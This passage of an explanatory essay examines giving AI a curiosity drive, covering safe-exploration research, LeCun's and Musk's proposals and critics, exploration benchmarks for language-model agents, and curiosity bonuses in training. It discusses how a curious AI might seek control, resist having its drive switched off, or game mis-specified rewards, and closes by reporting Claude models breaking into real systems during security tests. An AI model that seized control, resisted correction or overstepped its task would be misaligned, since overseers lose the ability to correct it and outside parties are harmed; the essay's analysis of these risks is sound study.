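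Neither penalty prevents damage while the agent is still learning. The agent learns what is irreversible partly by doing irreversible things. Turner and colleagues let their agent act at random for the first 4,000 of 6,000 training episodes. The penalties also measure only the agent's own future abilities, as Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith (2023) point out in *Epistemic Side Effects*. In one of their experiments, a kitchen robot put the dishes away in the wrong cupboard, and the next person needed seven extra steps. The robot could easily have moved the dishes back, so a penalty for lost reachability would be very small.

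Adding an impact penalty alone also doesn't stop the theorem from applying, because the penalty only changes the reward. An agent guaranteed to eventually maximise the penalised reward would still have to try everything to find out which actions are penalised.

### Exploring within a safety budget

Recent work on robots gives up the guarantee for all computable worlds and aims to keep the agent safe throughout learning in a narrower class. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) points out that every policy along the way then has to be safe, and that the agent can't just stop right before an unsafe state. In one approach, *ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024), the agent seeks out whatever its world model is uncertain about while assuming the worst about safety.

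*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) takes this further by letting the agent be curious mainly in simulation. The agent practises in its own learned world model, where an intrinsic reward draws it toward uncertain outcomes and its mistakes do no real damage. In the real world, a cautious policy that the designer already trusts can take over. Before each action, the program adds the safety cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking the action and then switching to the cautious policy. If the total reaches the safety budget, the cautious policy acts instead.

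Suppose the cost is the strain on a glass block and the budget is 1. Earlier drops have used 0.6. The world model predicts that one more drop, followed by gentle placement, would add 0.3, plus a margin of 0.2 because its estimate for this height is uncertain. The total of 1.1 exceeds the budget, so the arm places the block gently. After more experience, the margin might shrink to 0.05, which would allow the same drop. In simulation, an attempt ends wherever the cautious policy would have taken over, so the agent learns to find better routes that stay within the budget.

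Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the expected cost stays within the budget in every episode and the agent's performance approaches that of the best safe policy. They also tested the method on real hardware. The proof requires a safe policy to start from, known limits on how sharply the world's behaviour can change, and a world model with reliable estimates of its own uncertainty. In their setting, the world also resets between episodes. An unmarked button that destroys the robot when pressed would violate the limits on sharp changes.

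*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) requires a plan to be safe under all of a finite set of sampled world models. The method guides exploration through a constraint on the agent's uncertainty, so it needs no separate curiosity bonus. Vignola, Lee and colleagues also report safe exploration on real robots. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that if the first policy is safe, then with high probability any violation of the safety limits throughout training stays below the bias of the program's estimates plus a sampling error that shrinks with more trials. Policies trained this way ran on a humanoid robot and flew a small drone between waypoints without collisions.

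All these robot methods need the designer to specify what counts as unsafe, so they cover only the damage the designer thought of, as the penalty for chips does.

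## Proposals to give powerful AI a drive for curiosity

The robots and game characters in the earlier cases could do little to change how people trained or supervised them, but a much more capable AI might be able to. Two well-known proposals would give such an AI a drive for curiosity. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, included this drive in a 2022 design so that the AI would learn more about the world. Elon Musk said in 2023 that his company xAI should make its AI as curious as possible, because a curious AI would want to keep humanity around.

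### LeCun's intrinsic cost module

Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) describes a design with six modules. Perception estimates the current state of the world, and short-term memory keeps track of it. An actor proposes sequences of actions, and a world model predicts where each one would lead. A cost module scores each predicted outcome by the "discomfort" it would cause the agent, and the agent carries out the first action of the sequence with the lowest score. The sixth module, the configurator, adjusts the other five for the task at hand.

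The cost module has a fixed part and a learned part. The fixed part, the intrinsic cost, measures immediate discomfort, such as damage to the robot. The learned part, the critic, predicts how much intrinsic cost lies further ahead. In simplified form, a plan of $T$ steps has the score

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} C_{\text{intrinsic}}(s_t) + C_{\text{critic}}(s_T)$$

The agent's long-term goals therefore all come from what the designer puts into the intrinsic cost. LeCun's paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, gives only a rough list, which the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes quotes in a critique, *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2023). The cost might be high when the robot's battery is low, when something strains its joints or when it wields a dangerous tool. It might be low when the robot stands up, sees joy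 in people nearby or enters a new situation.

LeCun proposes a curiosity drive so that the agent's world model trains on as wide a variety of situations as possible. Although he includes curiosity as a means to better training, the agent would pursue it as an end in itself. LeCun also wants the module containing this drive to be immutable, so that the agent's behaviour can't drift in a bad direction as it learns.

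*Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* (Dupoux, LeCun and Malik, 2026) proposes combining a system that learns by observing with one that learns by acting, and adding a controller that decides when to explore, plan or act. Novelty, uncertainty and prediction error can serve as internal rewards. The controller stays fixed during the agent's life, but an outer search, loosely modelled on evolution, would run millions of simulated lifetimes to adjust the controller and the starting state of the other two systems. People would supply only the environments and a measure of success over a whole lifetime, so they might not know in advance how strongly the resulting agent would seek novelty.

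### Why a curious AI might seek control

Byrnes's objection is based on instrumental convergence, the idea that almost any goal gives an agent reason to stay alive, gather resources and keep others from changing its goals. An AI with a drive for novelty has a reason to get control of its situation, because people might not offer it enough novelty and control would let it explore without asking permission.

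Suppose an AI receives a reward of 1 per step for new material, with a discount factor of 0.99, so that an endless supply is worth 100. If people confined the AI to familiar surroundings, the reward would fall to 0.2 per step, worth 20. An AI that gives this a 10% probability has an expected loss of 8, so it has an incentive to adopt any plan that removes the risk and sacrifices less than 8 in reward. With a discount factor of 0.999, the expected loss is 80. The block-stacking arm had no such option because none of its actions affected how many kinds of drop were available.

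A fading bonus eventually stops the arm from dropping the block, but it adds to the problem for an AI in the open world. The AI could look for something else that is new, and the faster the bonus for familiar things fades, the more new material it needs.

Csaky (2026), who supports curious AI, makes a similar prediction and regards it as an advantage. *Artificial Agency Program* proposes agents whose main reward is learning progress, minus penalties for sensing, acting, computing and remembering. Csaky writes that curiosity "creates pressure for *capability expansion*". If poor sensors limit what the agent can learn, it should put resources into better ones, and likewise for memory, computing power and its means of acting on the world. Csaky expects this investment to stop when the penalties outweigh the gains, and plans to test it first in small grid worlds where the designer controls how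 much the agent can see and do. The penalties limit expansion, but the formula has no term for whether people want the agent to expand.

Byrnes argues that LeCun may not be able to leave curiosity out, because it is plausibly essential for the AI to work at all. He adds that removing it would not be enough, because an AI that wanted to design a better solar cell would still have reasons to seek control. This second point weakens the case against curiosity in particular, since any ambitious goal raises the same problem.

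Curiosity gives an AI a goal of its own that can compete directly with people's welfare. In an online discussion, Byrnes imagines an AI that could save him from a burning house but is also curious about how people behave when they are on fire. An AI that wanted information only to help it save him would gain nothing by watching him burn.

Another possible reply is that people are curious too and can be excellent colleagues if treated well. Byrnes answers that most people also have built-in motives towards kindness, friendship and following norms, and that nobody knows how to write these into an intrinsic cost. LeCun's list does mention enjoying human company and seeing people happy. Byrnes imagines building this with a network trained on human ratings of how happy, sociable and full of praise the people in a video are. An AI could get top scores from that network by strapping people into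 beds and constantly supplying them with heroin, as long as they kept thanking it.

Dupoux and colleagues, including LeCun, accept part of the concern in a later paper. They point out that animals evolved to reproduce but often act on stand-ins for that goal, such as exploration and play, which can lead to addiction or self-harm when they no longer fit the environment. Artificial agents with similar drives may have similar weaknesses. The researchers also say that more freedom to explore makes it harder to guarantee that a system keeps to its intended goals, and suggest that people may need to audit the controller and be able to intervene in it. They do not specify how, and they expect fully autonomous systems of this kind to be decades away.

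### Switching the drive off

Byrnes suggests in the same online discussion that an AI may need a curiosity drive only early in its training. Once the AI is intelligent enough, designers could plausibly switch the drive off without making it less capable, because the AI would understand that finding things out serves its other goals. He compares this to reading an extremely boring book because it will help with a project. Similarly, a chess program learns to protect its queen without a built-in drive to do so, because losing it usually loses the game.

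LeCun's design partly allows for this. The intrinsic cost is immutable, but LeCun says the configurator may modulate it to drive different behaviour at different times, so the configurator could perhaps turn the curiosity term down to zero. The critic would also need retraining, because it learned to predict costs that included curiosity and would otherwise keep favouring plans that lead to new situations. Mark and colleagues' experiments, in which a new policy learned from old experience without the bonus, suggest that such retraining can work, although their agents were simple and could not resist it.

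A highly capable AI might resist having its curiosity drive switched off. Byrnes himself argues that an agent has reason to prevent changes to what it wants, and an AI that values novelty would get less of it without the drive. The designers would have to switch the drive off after the AI is capable enough to do without it, but before the AI is capable enough to resist. Nobody has shown that such a period exists, or how to recognise it.

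### Does a capable AI need the drive?

In *A mind needn't be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity* (2023), the researcher Nate Soares distinguishes three things that he thinks arguments for a curious AI often confuse: curious behaviour, such as noticing a surprise and investigating until it makes sense; the drive that evolution used to produce this behaviour in people; and curiosity as something people value for its own sake. An AI that achieves difficult things will probably have to behave curiously, but it won't necessarily have anything like the human drive or care about discovery once it has the knowledge it needs.

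Soares makes the same distinction for survival. An AI that has to fetch coffee should avoid walking in front of trucks, but it doesn't need a fear of death to do so, because it can work out that it couldn't fetch the coffee if it were wrecked.

In a comment under Soares's essay, the writer Gwern argues that machines may need little curiosity even as behaviour. A kitten has to play because nobody can copy an adult cat's skills into its brain. A robot cat could start with a fully trained network and adapt to its new body within seconds or minutes. If that wasn't enough, it could learn from recordings of every other robot cat, whereas animals can pass on only a little of what they know. Machines can also learn from records of human exploration, including many years of video of people attempting stupid stunts.

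Gwern also describes a population that explores although none of its members is curious. The method is posterior sampling, which the previous section called Thompson sampling, applied across many robots. Each robot acts as if one theory were certainly true, and the number of robots acting on a theory is proportional to how plausible it is. Suppose 1,000 delivery robots share a 5% belief that a short cut across a frozen lake is safe. About 50 of them set off across the ice, while the rest go round. If the ice breaks, the others learn from the loss.

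This arrangement also changes the practical meaning of the theorem about traps, because a population can continue after losing individual explorers, while a single agent can't. But having many robots doesn't protect against an accident that destroys something they all depend on, or something that belongs to other people.

An unnamed commenter on the same page objects that this explains how a superintelligent AI could do without a drive, but not how it becomes superintelligent. A drive adds to the reward signal and lets a system improve through free play, so the commenter expects powerful AI to have one unless designers work hard to avoid it.

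Experiments support each side on different tasks. Gwern says that even random exploration works surprisingly well, as it did on the mostly easy Atari games. But agents without an exploration bonus made almost no progress in Montezuma's Revenge or the all-or-nothing stacking task. A curiosity drive seems most needed where rewards are rare and there are no human examples to copy. Even there, the commenter's argument supports a bonus during training, not necessarily a finished AI that values novelty. Separate policies can provide the first without the second.

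### Value of information instead of curiosity

Soares returned to the question with Eliezer Yudkowsky in *Curiosity Isn't Convergent* (2025), an online supplement to their book on superintelligence. They expect a superintelligence to decide what to investigate by estimating how useful the information would be for its goals, without needing a drive for curiosity.

An obvious objection is that some worthwhile investigations look worthless beforehand. A curious person might dig up an odd patch of soil for no particular reason and find treasure. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a mind can learn from past cases how often such investigations succeed. Suppose a find is worth 300 times the effort of digging. If one odd patch in 500 hides something, the average return is 0.6 times the effort, so digging isn't worthwhile. If experience shows that one in 200 does, the average return is 1.5 times the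 effort, and the mind starts digging, without enjoying it or knowing what it will find.

They think such a mind could do better than human curiosity, which is poorly matched to what is now useful to know. For example, students often find the physics of lightning dull, although it is far more useful in practice than stories about Thor.

To consider whether an AI without a curiosity drive would want to add one, Yudkowsky and Soares compare the drive to a pill that makes people feel delighted whenever they open a car door. The pill wouldn't help anyone buy groceries, and some people might stand in the car park opening and closing the door. The block-stacking arm has a similar problem, since its reward makes dropping the block an end in itself.

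Another of their examples shows how instrumental curiosity can end. In it, an AI that cares only about eating tasty cheesecake controls a billion galaxies. It might spend a million years and one whole galaxy trying every plausible recipe, then make the best one until the end of time. This would be a huge amount of exploration, but it would use only a billionth of the AI's resources. An AI with terminal curiosity would have a reason to keep trying new recipes even when it no longer expected to find a better one.

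Yudkowsky and Soares call the value-of-information calculation the most likely outcome, but they allow that language models may end up valuing some useful strategies for their own sake, as people do. They also allow that an AI rewarded early on for exploring at random might develop its own instincts about information, though they doubt that such instincts would look much like human curiosity.

They also say that an AI with a curiosity drive might replace it with a more efficient calculation. This is harder to reconcile with another part of their argument, in which an AI that wants only titanium cubes refuses to become a happier AI with other goals because that would mean fewer cubes. By the same reasoning, an AI that values discovery for its own sake should refuse to give up its curiosity drive. It would replace the drive only if it interfered with something the AI wanted more.

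### When a reward pays for the means

A curiosity drive rewards a means as if it were an end. Marklund and colleagues use a three-state example to prove how badly this can go wrong. An agent starts in a common state, where the true reward is 0. At each step, it can try to leave, which succeeds with a small probability $\epsilon$ and takes it to an intermediate state, where the true reward is −1. From there it can stay or move to the goal, which earns a large reward $M$ and sends it back to the common state.

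With $M = 100$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, a full round takes 102 steps on average and earns 99, or about 0.97 per step, which is the best the agent can do. The worst it can do is −1 per step, by staying in the intermediate state forever.

Now suppose the designer's reward is correct except that it gives 5 for the intermediate state, because that state leads to the goal. The agent gets 5 per step by staying there, but only about 1.03 per step by completing full rounds, each of which gives 105 over 102 steps. It therefore stays, which is the worst possible result by the true standard. Any reward above about 0.99 for the intermediate state would have the same effect, even though the goal gives 100.

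Marklund and colleagues state the result for a reward $\hat r$ that mixes the true reward $r$ with the value $V^*$, which measures how much reward a state leads to later:

$$\hat r = (1-\beta)\,r + \beta V^*$$

This leaves out a possible change of scale, which doesn't affect the agent's choices. They prove that if $\beta$ stays above some fixed positive number, however small, the agent ends up in the intermediate state when $M$ is large enough and $\epsilon$ is small enough. With the numbers above, a $\beta$ of just over 0.02 is enough.

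A curiosity bonus does not quite fit this definition. It rewards novelty whether or not the novelty leads anywhere, so it isn't a mixture of reward and value. The reward for the intermediate state also stays the same however long the agent remains there, while many curiosity bonuses fade. Marklund and colleagues compare policies by their average reward over unlimited time. A bonus that fades to zero adds nothing to that average, so it can't change which policy is best by their measure, though it can cause a long delay. The result carries over most directly when the supply of novelty never runs out, which is more plausible for a powerful AI in the open world than for an arm with one block.

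The theorem covers only the three-state example, but Marklund and colleagues expect similar trouble wherever high-reward states are hard to revisit and the unrewarding states that lead to them are easy to revisit. Research could meet both conditions. An AI that develops drugs might produce a successful one every few years, while it can run informative experiments every day at some cost. If it gets even a small reward for informative experiments, it might get more reward by continuing to experiment than by finishing a drug.

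Their paper also suggests how an AI could come to value curiosity without anyone programming it to. Designers often train a reward model on people's choices between short stretches of behaviour. People tend to choose partly by what they expect to happen afterwards, just as someone who dislikes vegetables may choose them for their health. The usual method treats each choice as if it depended only on what happened within the stretches. Marklund and colleagues prove that when people compare single steps, this method learns $V^*$ instead of the reward, under certain conditions and with unlimited data.

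In Montezuma's Revenge, an agent trained with a reward model based on human feedback stayed at the top of a ladder instead of continuing to a key, because the model rewarded it for being there. If people prefer an AI that investigates anomalies because they expect useful discoveries, a reward model could likewise learn to reward the investigation itself.

### Musk's maximally curious AI

Musk proposed making AI safe by making it curious. He described the plan in an online discussion in July 2023, which the blogger Scott Alexander quotes at length in *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023). Musk said a maximally curious AI that tries to understand the universe would favour humanity because "humanity is just much more interesting than not". He also said Earth is far more interesting than Mars. He preferred this plan to programming morality into an AI, which raises the question of whose morality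 to use. He also worried that an AI given a description of good behaviour could easily flip to the opposite, a theory known as the Waluigi effect.

Musk gave a fuller version of this argument in a 2026 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast. He said an AI can't understand the universe unless it exists, so it would want intelligence to survive and spread. It would also want to know where humanity is heading, which it could never find out if it wiped humanity out. In his view, killing everyone would free up only enough material for slightly more robots or solar cells, and the AI would learn little from more identical robots.

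Earth intercepts only about one two-billionth of the Sun's light, so an AI that could build in space would gain little energy by taking over the planet. But human history would be very hard to replace once it had stopped. If an AI valued knowledge above all and had plenty of room elsewhere, leaving people alone could preserve a unique source of knowledge while giving up little energy.

### What would a curious AI do with people?

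Alexander shares Musk's affection for curiosity but thinks a maximally curious AI would be dangerous even if xAI succeeded in building one. Scientists are curious about fruit flies, but their curiosity usually harms the flies. An AI might find suffering more interesting than happiness, or let half of humanity flourish and use the other half as a control group. Fortune (2023) made a similar point with Harlan Ellison's story "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream", in which a supercomputer keeps five people alive to torture them.

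Alexander also expects the AI's interest in people to wear off. Researchers have built colonies of happy rats to see what would happen, and once they knew, they went back to experiments such as timing how long rats struggle before they drown. An AI that had studied human happiness long enough might want to replace people with intelligent lizards. It might not need living people, since it could dissect a few thousand, scan the rest and run simulations. Soares also argues that keeping humans around is not the most efficient way to satisfy a curiosity drive.

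A recording or a simulation of humanity might preserve enough information for the AI's purposes without preserving the people. This possibility challenges the strongest part of Musk's argument, that humanity is a unique source of information. How much information the AI would lose depends on how well it could simulate people, which nobody knows.

The definition of curiosity also matters, and none of the bonuses in the earlier cases rewards an AI for people doing well. An AI rewarded for prediction error could prefer random noise to people, as agents preferred a noisy television to a maze. One rewarded for learning progress would be interested in people only while its predictions of them were improving. An AI given a count bonus would favour whatever it had encountered least, which might be creatures it had made itself.

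Alexander's other main objection is that nobody knows how to give an AI the intended kind of curiosity. Suppose xAI rewards every action that looks curious, and the AI passes every test by uncovering lost Mayan cities in Guatemala and sending probes to Neptune's moons. It might have learned to want to know where every atom in the solar system is. An empty solar system would be the easiest to know completely, so a powerful enough AI might destroy the solar system. Or it might be curious only about things that already exist, and forbid people to have children because they would complicate what it is studying. Either goal would explain the AI's behaviour in training as well as the one Musk has in mind.

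Alexander acknowledges that other developers face this problem whatever goal they choose, but he thinks curiosity makes it harder to solve. Companies can test how well an AI follows instructions every time someone uses it for office work, but a maximally curious AI has no everyday use. It would also be an unreliable helper in safety research, because it might find another subject, such as insects, more interesting.

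The most important part of Alexander's alternative is to build an AI that follows orders first. Musk could then order it to be curious, and tell it to stop if it began dissecting people. If he built a maximally curious AI first, he couldn't reverse the decision. Alexander sees little evidence for the Waluigi effect, but notes that if it were real, a curious AI could also flip to the opposite goal, and might sterilise the Earth because it preferred boring moon dust.

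### What Musk and xAI say now

Musk still names curiosity as a priority for AI, but no longer as the only one. In December 2025, Newsio (2025) reported that he had called truth, beauty and curiosity "the three most important things for AI" on a podcast. He stressed truth in particular, arguing that an AI that learns from online sources will absorb many lies.

Earlier that year, in July, Fortune (2025) reported that xAI was removing posts in which its chatbot, Grok, attacked Jews and called itself "MechaHitler". The posts illustrate Alexander's point that companies can't yet reliably make an AI behave as they intend. They don't test Musk's theory, because nothing suggests that curiosity caused them.

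In the 2026 interview, Musk presented curiosity as something an AI needs in order to understand the universe, which is xAI's stated mission. Wanting to understand everything for its own sake is also a form of terminal curiosity, so this changes the argument less than it might seem to. Dwarkesh Patel, the host, objected that people also try to understand the universe but do not try to spread chimpanzees across it. Musk replied that people have made protected zones for chimpanzees when they could have exterminated them. On that analogy, humanity would survive on terms that the AI sets.

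Patel also asked why an AI would consider people the most interesting use of their atoms. Musk answered that people are more interesting than rocks and that copies of one robot would add little interest. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, replies in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk* (2026) that the AI could make its robots different from one another. Curiosity would protect people only if they were more interesting than the best alternative the AI could create.

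Mowshowitz also distinguishes wanting to understand the universe from wanting it to be interesting. An AI that wants understanding could make the universe simpler. For example, it could predict where humanity will go most easily if humanity went nowhere. An AI that wants the universe to be as interesting as possible might redesign human life to be more interesting to watch, which might not be pleasant to live through.

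Musk conceded that his argument is about probabilities and that Grok might not follow its mission. He said he would also tell Grok not to forget to expand human consciousness, a separate instruction that does not follow from curiosity. He wants tools that detect an AI's mistakes and attempts at deception and trace them back through its network to the training that caused them. Patel pointed out that an AI could design a working rocket engine and still lie to people about it. Musk answered that nobody can fool physics, which addresses whether the engine works but not whether the AI is honest about it.

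According to Mowshowitz, xAI's former safety team has left. Musk responded that safety teams have no real power and serve to reassure outsiders, and that safety is everyone's job at xAI.

Alexander and Musk disagree most about control. Alexander wants people to remain able to tell an AI to stop, while Musk thinks it foolish to expect humans to control something vastly smarter than they are. If Musk is right, an AI's initial values matter a great deal, and he calls understanding the universe the best goal he can think of. But this assumes that somebody will build such an AI. Rob Bensinger, whom Mowshowitz quotes, rejects that assumption and calls for an international ban on developing superintelligence.

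## Language-model agents that experiment too little or exceed their task

Musk and LeCun want to build curiosity into future AI. Some of today's language models would benefit from more curiosity when they control a robot, because they repeat a failing plan when a small experiment would reveal a better one. Language-model agents have also gone far beyond their assigned tasks. The AI company Anthropic attributed the incidents it assessed in 2026 to something other than curiosity, though such behavior can resemble it.

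### A T made of three cubes

*BuilderBench* (Ghugare, Creus Castanyer and colleagues, 2025) gives language models more than 50 building tasks with a simulated robot arm and cubes 4 centimetres wide. The agent receives a target position for the centre of each cube. It can tell a built-in planner to pick up a cube and put it down at any place and angle, so it doesn't have to work out the arm's movements.

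One target is a T, with one cube on the table and two side by side on top of it. The centres of the upper cubes are 2 centimetres to either side of the middle. The lower cube also extends only 2 centimetres to either side, so each upper cube balances exactly on its edge, and a slight nudge from the gripper tips it off. The solution is to turn the lower cube by 45 degrees first, so that two of its corners point along the bar of the T. Half its diagonal is

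$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times 4\sqrt{2} \approx 2.83 \text{ cm}$$

so the centre of each upper cube is now 0.83 centimetres inside a corner, and both cubes stay up.

An agent based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had three trials and kept notes between them. In the first trial, it put the same cube on the base three times without turning the base, and the cube fell each time. *AI Agents that Generate Knowledge Must Learn via Interaction*, by Ghugare, Narasimhan and Eysenbach, reproduces some of the agent's notes. The agent recognised that the cubes overlapped too little to be stable, but it supposed that the two upper cubes would steady each other once both were in place. By the end of the third trial, it was holding one of the upper cubes in its gripper and had concluded that two cubes out of three was the most it could achieve and that a creative solution was unlikely. Every command to place a cube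 included an angle, so the agent could have tried a different angle in a few seconds of simulated time.

Ghugare and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.6, GPT 5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash once on each task. On the 23 easy tasks, which require only picking up and placing, the agents that kept notes averaged over 90%. On the 27 hard tasks, the best agent, based on Gemini 3 Flash, solved two, and nearly all the others solved none. The researchers also trained seven reinforcement learning algorithms from scratch on tasks with up to four cubes, and none had any success on the more complex structures.

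The researchers blame a lack of exploration, saying that the models always choose the action they expect to finish the task at once. This is slightly too strong, because the agent did plan an experiment on another task. Told to make two cubes stay in mid-air, it decided to test for an invisible base, although the cubes had already fallen to the table in the first trial. The set-up may also discourage experiments, since the agent is told to choose actions that meet the success condition and the clock runs throughout. An arm that turns and flips blocks in free play for a curiosity bonus might have found the turned base by accident.

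### How newer models do

The models in those tests were among the strongest available in March 2026, and newer ones do much better on another test of exploration, ARC-AGI-3. It consists of small turn-based games without instructions, in which the player must work out the rules and the goal by acting. ARC Prize runs the test, and its *Results* lists a score of 7.78% for GPT-5.6 in July 2026. By November, GPT-6.2 had scored 100%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon 99.09% and Claude Fable 5.2 97.72%.

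The models were selective in what they tried. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to keep their lead on this measure. Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 when it could keep its earlier reasoning but 62.7% when it could keep only its own notes, so some of the rise in scores since July may come from better memory. The games also have fixed rules and a definite goal, unlike most of the real world.

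Physics puzzles are closer to block building, and Astra still failed at them without experiments. *Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents* (Chandra, Dhanuka and colleagues, 2026) used puzzles in which the agent decides where to drop a ball, for example onto a catapult that flings a second ball at a target. On the two hardest levels, Astra solved 6% and 0% of the puzzles alone, and 100% and 76% with the researchers' method.

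In this method, the agent experiments in a simulator, and a language model then compares its successes with its failures and writes short lessons for later puzzles. One lesson was to try the midpoint whenever a small change in the drop height greatly changes where the ball lands. In one puzzle, the target was at 3.50. A drop from height −0.5 sent the ball to 4.78, and a drop from height 0 sent it to −0.92, behind the catapult. The agent then tried −0.25, and the ball landed close enough to the target, at 3.29.

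Claude Sonnet 4.6 needed both experiments and lessons to do well. When it could experiment but kept no lessons, it solved 11% and 20% of the puzzles on these two levels. When it also kept lessons, it solved 83% and 96%. With the lessons but no feedback from the simulator, it averaged 19%. The curiosity here is instrumental, since the agent experiments to solve the puzzle.

Experimenting with a robot arm is harder still, partly because an agent that handles objects badly can't carry out the experiments it plans. In *EmbodiedLab*, Gao, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave seven recent models a simulated arm and 35 laboratory tasks, such as measuring the stiffness of a spring, without telling them how to do the tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with 41.4%. The researchers then took over parts of the work on five tasks.

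| What the agent does itself | GPT-6 Astra | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| Operates the equipment and reads the instruments, with a method supplied | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| Plans and reads the instruments, while a program carries out every operation | 90% | 80% | 70% |

The models could evidently plan these experiments but not perform them. This matters for five other tasks, such as building the strongest possible bridge, where the agent should compare several designs. In 80% of runs it measured at most one. In 66% it never measured a design of its own, often because it hadn't managed to seat a block or mount a lens, so the cause may differ from that of the T-block failure, which looks similar. A lack of exploration probably explains some of the rest. Among the unsuccessful runs that the agents ended themselves, 51% left more than a third of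 the budget unused. Clumsiness is a weaker explanation in BuilderBench, where the planner did most of the handling.

Gao and colleagues also checked for side effects. On the 30 measurement tasks, a correct answer counts only if every part the agent moved is back in its place. Even the three strongest models often left parts out of place.

Inspecting before acting also seems to help in software. *OpenGameEval* (Turkel, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gave 13 models 84 tasks in a game engine, with separate tools for inspecting and editing objects. On tasks that changed only the scene, runs in which the model inspected every relevant object before acting on it succeeded 13.4 percentage points more often than runs in which it inspected none. The comparison controls for task and model, but it doesn't prove that inspection caused the success.

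### Adding a bonus to language-model training

Developers train language models by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics. As training goes on, a model's answers to the same problem tend to become more alike, so the model stops finding new solutions. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) lists rewards for novelty as one of five kinds of remedy.

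Dai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *CDE*, short for Curiosity-Driven Exploration, first tried a visit count. They converted each answer into a short code and counted how often each code came up. Most answers fell under the same few codes, so nearly everything counted as familiar. (The arm that recorded height to a hundredth of a millimetre had the opposite problem.) They then used the model's own surprise instead:

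1. The model writes several answers to one problem.
2. A program checks each final answer and assigns the task reward $r$.
3. The bonus $B$ measures how improbable the model found its own answer. If $\pi_t$ is the probability it gave to the $t$th of $T$ word fragments, then

$$B = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log \pi_t$$

4. The answer receives the task reward plus a capped bonus:

$$\tilde r = r + \omega \min\!\left(\frac{|r|}{\kappa},\; \alpha B\right)$$

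5. Training compares the answers to the same problem. It subtracts their average reward from each one's reward, divides by the spread, and makes the answers with a positive result more likely.

The number $\alpha$ scales the bonus, $\kappa$ sets the cap and $\omega$ shrinks during training. Suppose a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one −1, with $\alpha = 0.3$, $\kappa = 4$ and $\omega = 1$. If the model gave each fragment a probability of 0.9, the bonus is 0.03. At 0.5 it is 0.21, and at 0.1 it would be 0.69, but the cap reduces it to 0.25. A wrong answer can therefore never score above −0.75, however improbable the model found it. Right and wrong answers both score higher when the model gave them a lower probability, up to the cap, so confident wrong answers score lowest.

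Taken literally, though, the formulas make the cap less protective than it looks. Suppose the model writes two wrong answers to a problem it can't solve, and they earn −0.97 and −0.79. The average is −0.88 and the spread is 0.09, so step 5 turns them into −1 and +1, the same results a wrong answer and a right one would get. When both answers are wrong, the bonus alone determines which one becomes more likely.

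Dai and colleagues trained one small model, with 4 billion parameters, and tested it on four sets of mathematics problems. The bonus raised its scores modestly, from 48.2 to 50.6 on average and from about 21 to about 23.5 on the two hardest sets, which came from a competition called AIME.

With the bonus, accuracy rose more slowly than under ordinary training at first but was higher later. When the bonus's weight $\omega$ stayed constant, the average score was 48.2, no better than without a bonus, and the variety of the model's answers kept fluctuating instead of settling. The best schedule kept the bonus strong at first and then removed it abruptly. Under ordinary training, the model gradually became as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones. The bonus had the welcome side effect of keeping it less confident in the wrong ones.

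A second version of *CDE* uses a kind of ensemble disagreement. Several networks estimate how likely a half-finished answer is to turn out right, and the model earns a bonus where their estimates differ. With 16 of these networks, the average score rose from 46.5 to 48.6. The disagreement shrank steadily during training, as it should for a bonus that is meant to fade.

*ExTra* (2026) bases its reward on how far apart two answers are in meaning, which it measures by comparing numerical summaries of their sentences. *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* (2026) trains agents that act over many steps and penalizes them for steps that reveal nothing new. An agent that can only avoid penalties, not earn rewards for novelty, gains nothing by putting off its task, however many new things there are to see. The block-stacking arm, by contrast, received a reward for every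 new drop, which could outweigh what it lost by delaying.

### Surprise at one's own words

*CDE*'s bonus measures how unusual an answer is for the model, which may have little to do with what the model has yet to learn about the world. Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, therefore object to calling it curiosity. Schmidhuber, who built the first curious systems, is one of the researchers. They reserve the word for an agent that meets four conditions:

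- It predicts how its surroundings will respond to its actions.
- Its predictions improve during the task because of what it observes.
- It chooses actions partly by where it expects those predictions to improve.
- The improvement outlasts the text that the model can take in at once.

Curiosity is "open-ended" when the agent also decides for itself what to investigate. Amayuelas and colleagues give the example of an agent studying a new material. If the agent tests a varied list of ideas in arbitrary order, it is only sampling. A curious agent predicts the result of each possible experiment under competing hypotheses, runs the experiment that would best distinguish between those hypotheses, and uses the result to guide what it does next.

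Amayuelas and colleagues conclude that current language-model agents explore by chance and not out of curiosity. GPT-6 Astra's play fits this conclusion poorly. ARC Prize found that in one maze game, Astra wrote programs to model the guards and patrols, and another to check its predictions against what it saw. That meets the first two conditions for curiosity. The third is harder to establish from outside, because a good player also investigates obstacles to winning. When the relevant computation happens inside a model, Amayuelas and colleagues would say only that nobody has demonstrated curiosity, which leaves open whether the model is curious.

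### Break-ins during security tests

Agents can also do more than their task allows. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of several incidents in which its Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The company judged the behaviour misaligned and attributed it to reckless pursuit of the task. The models had discounted evidence that the systems were real.

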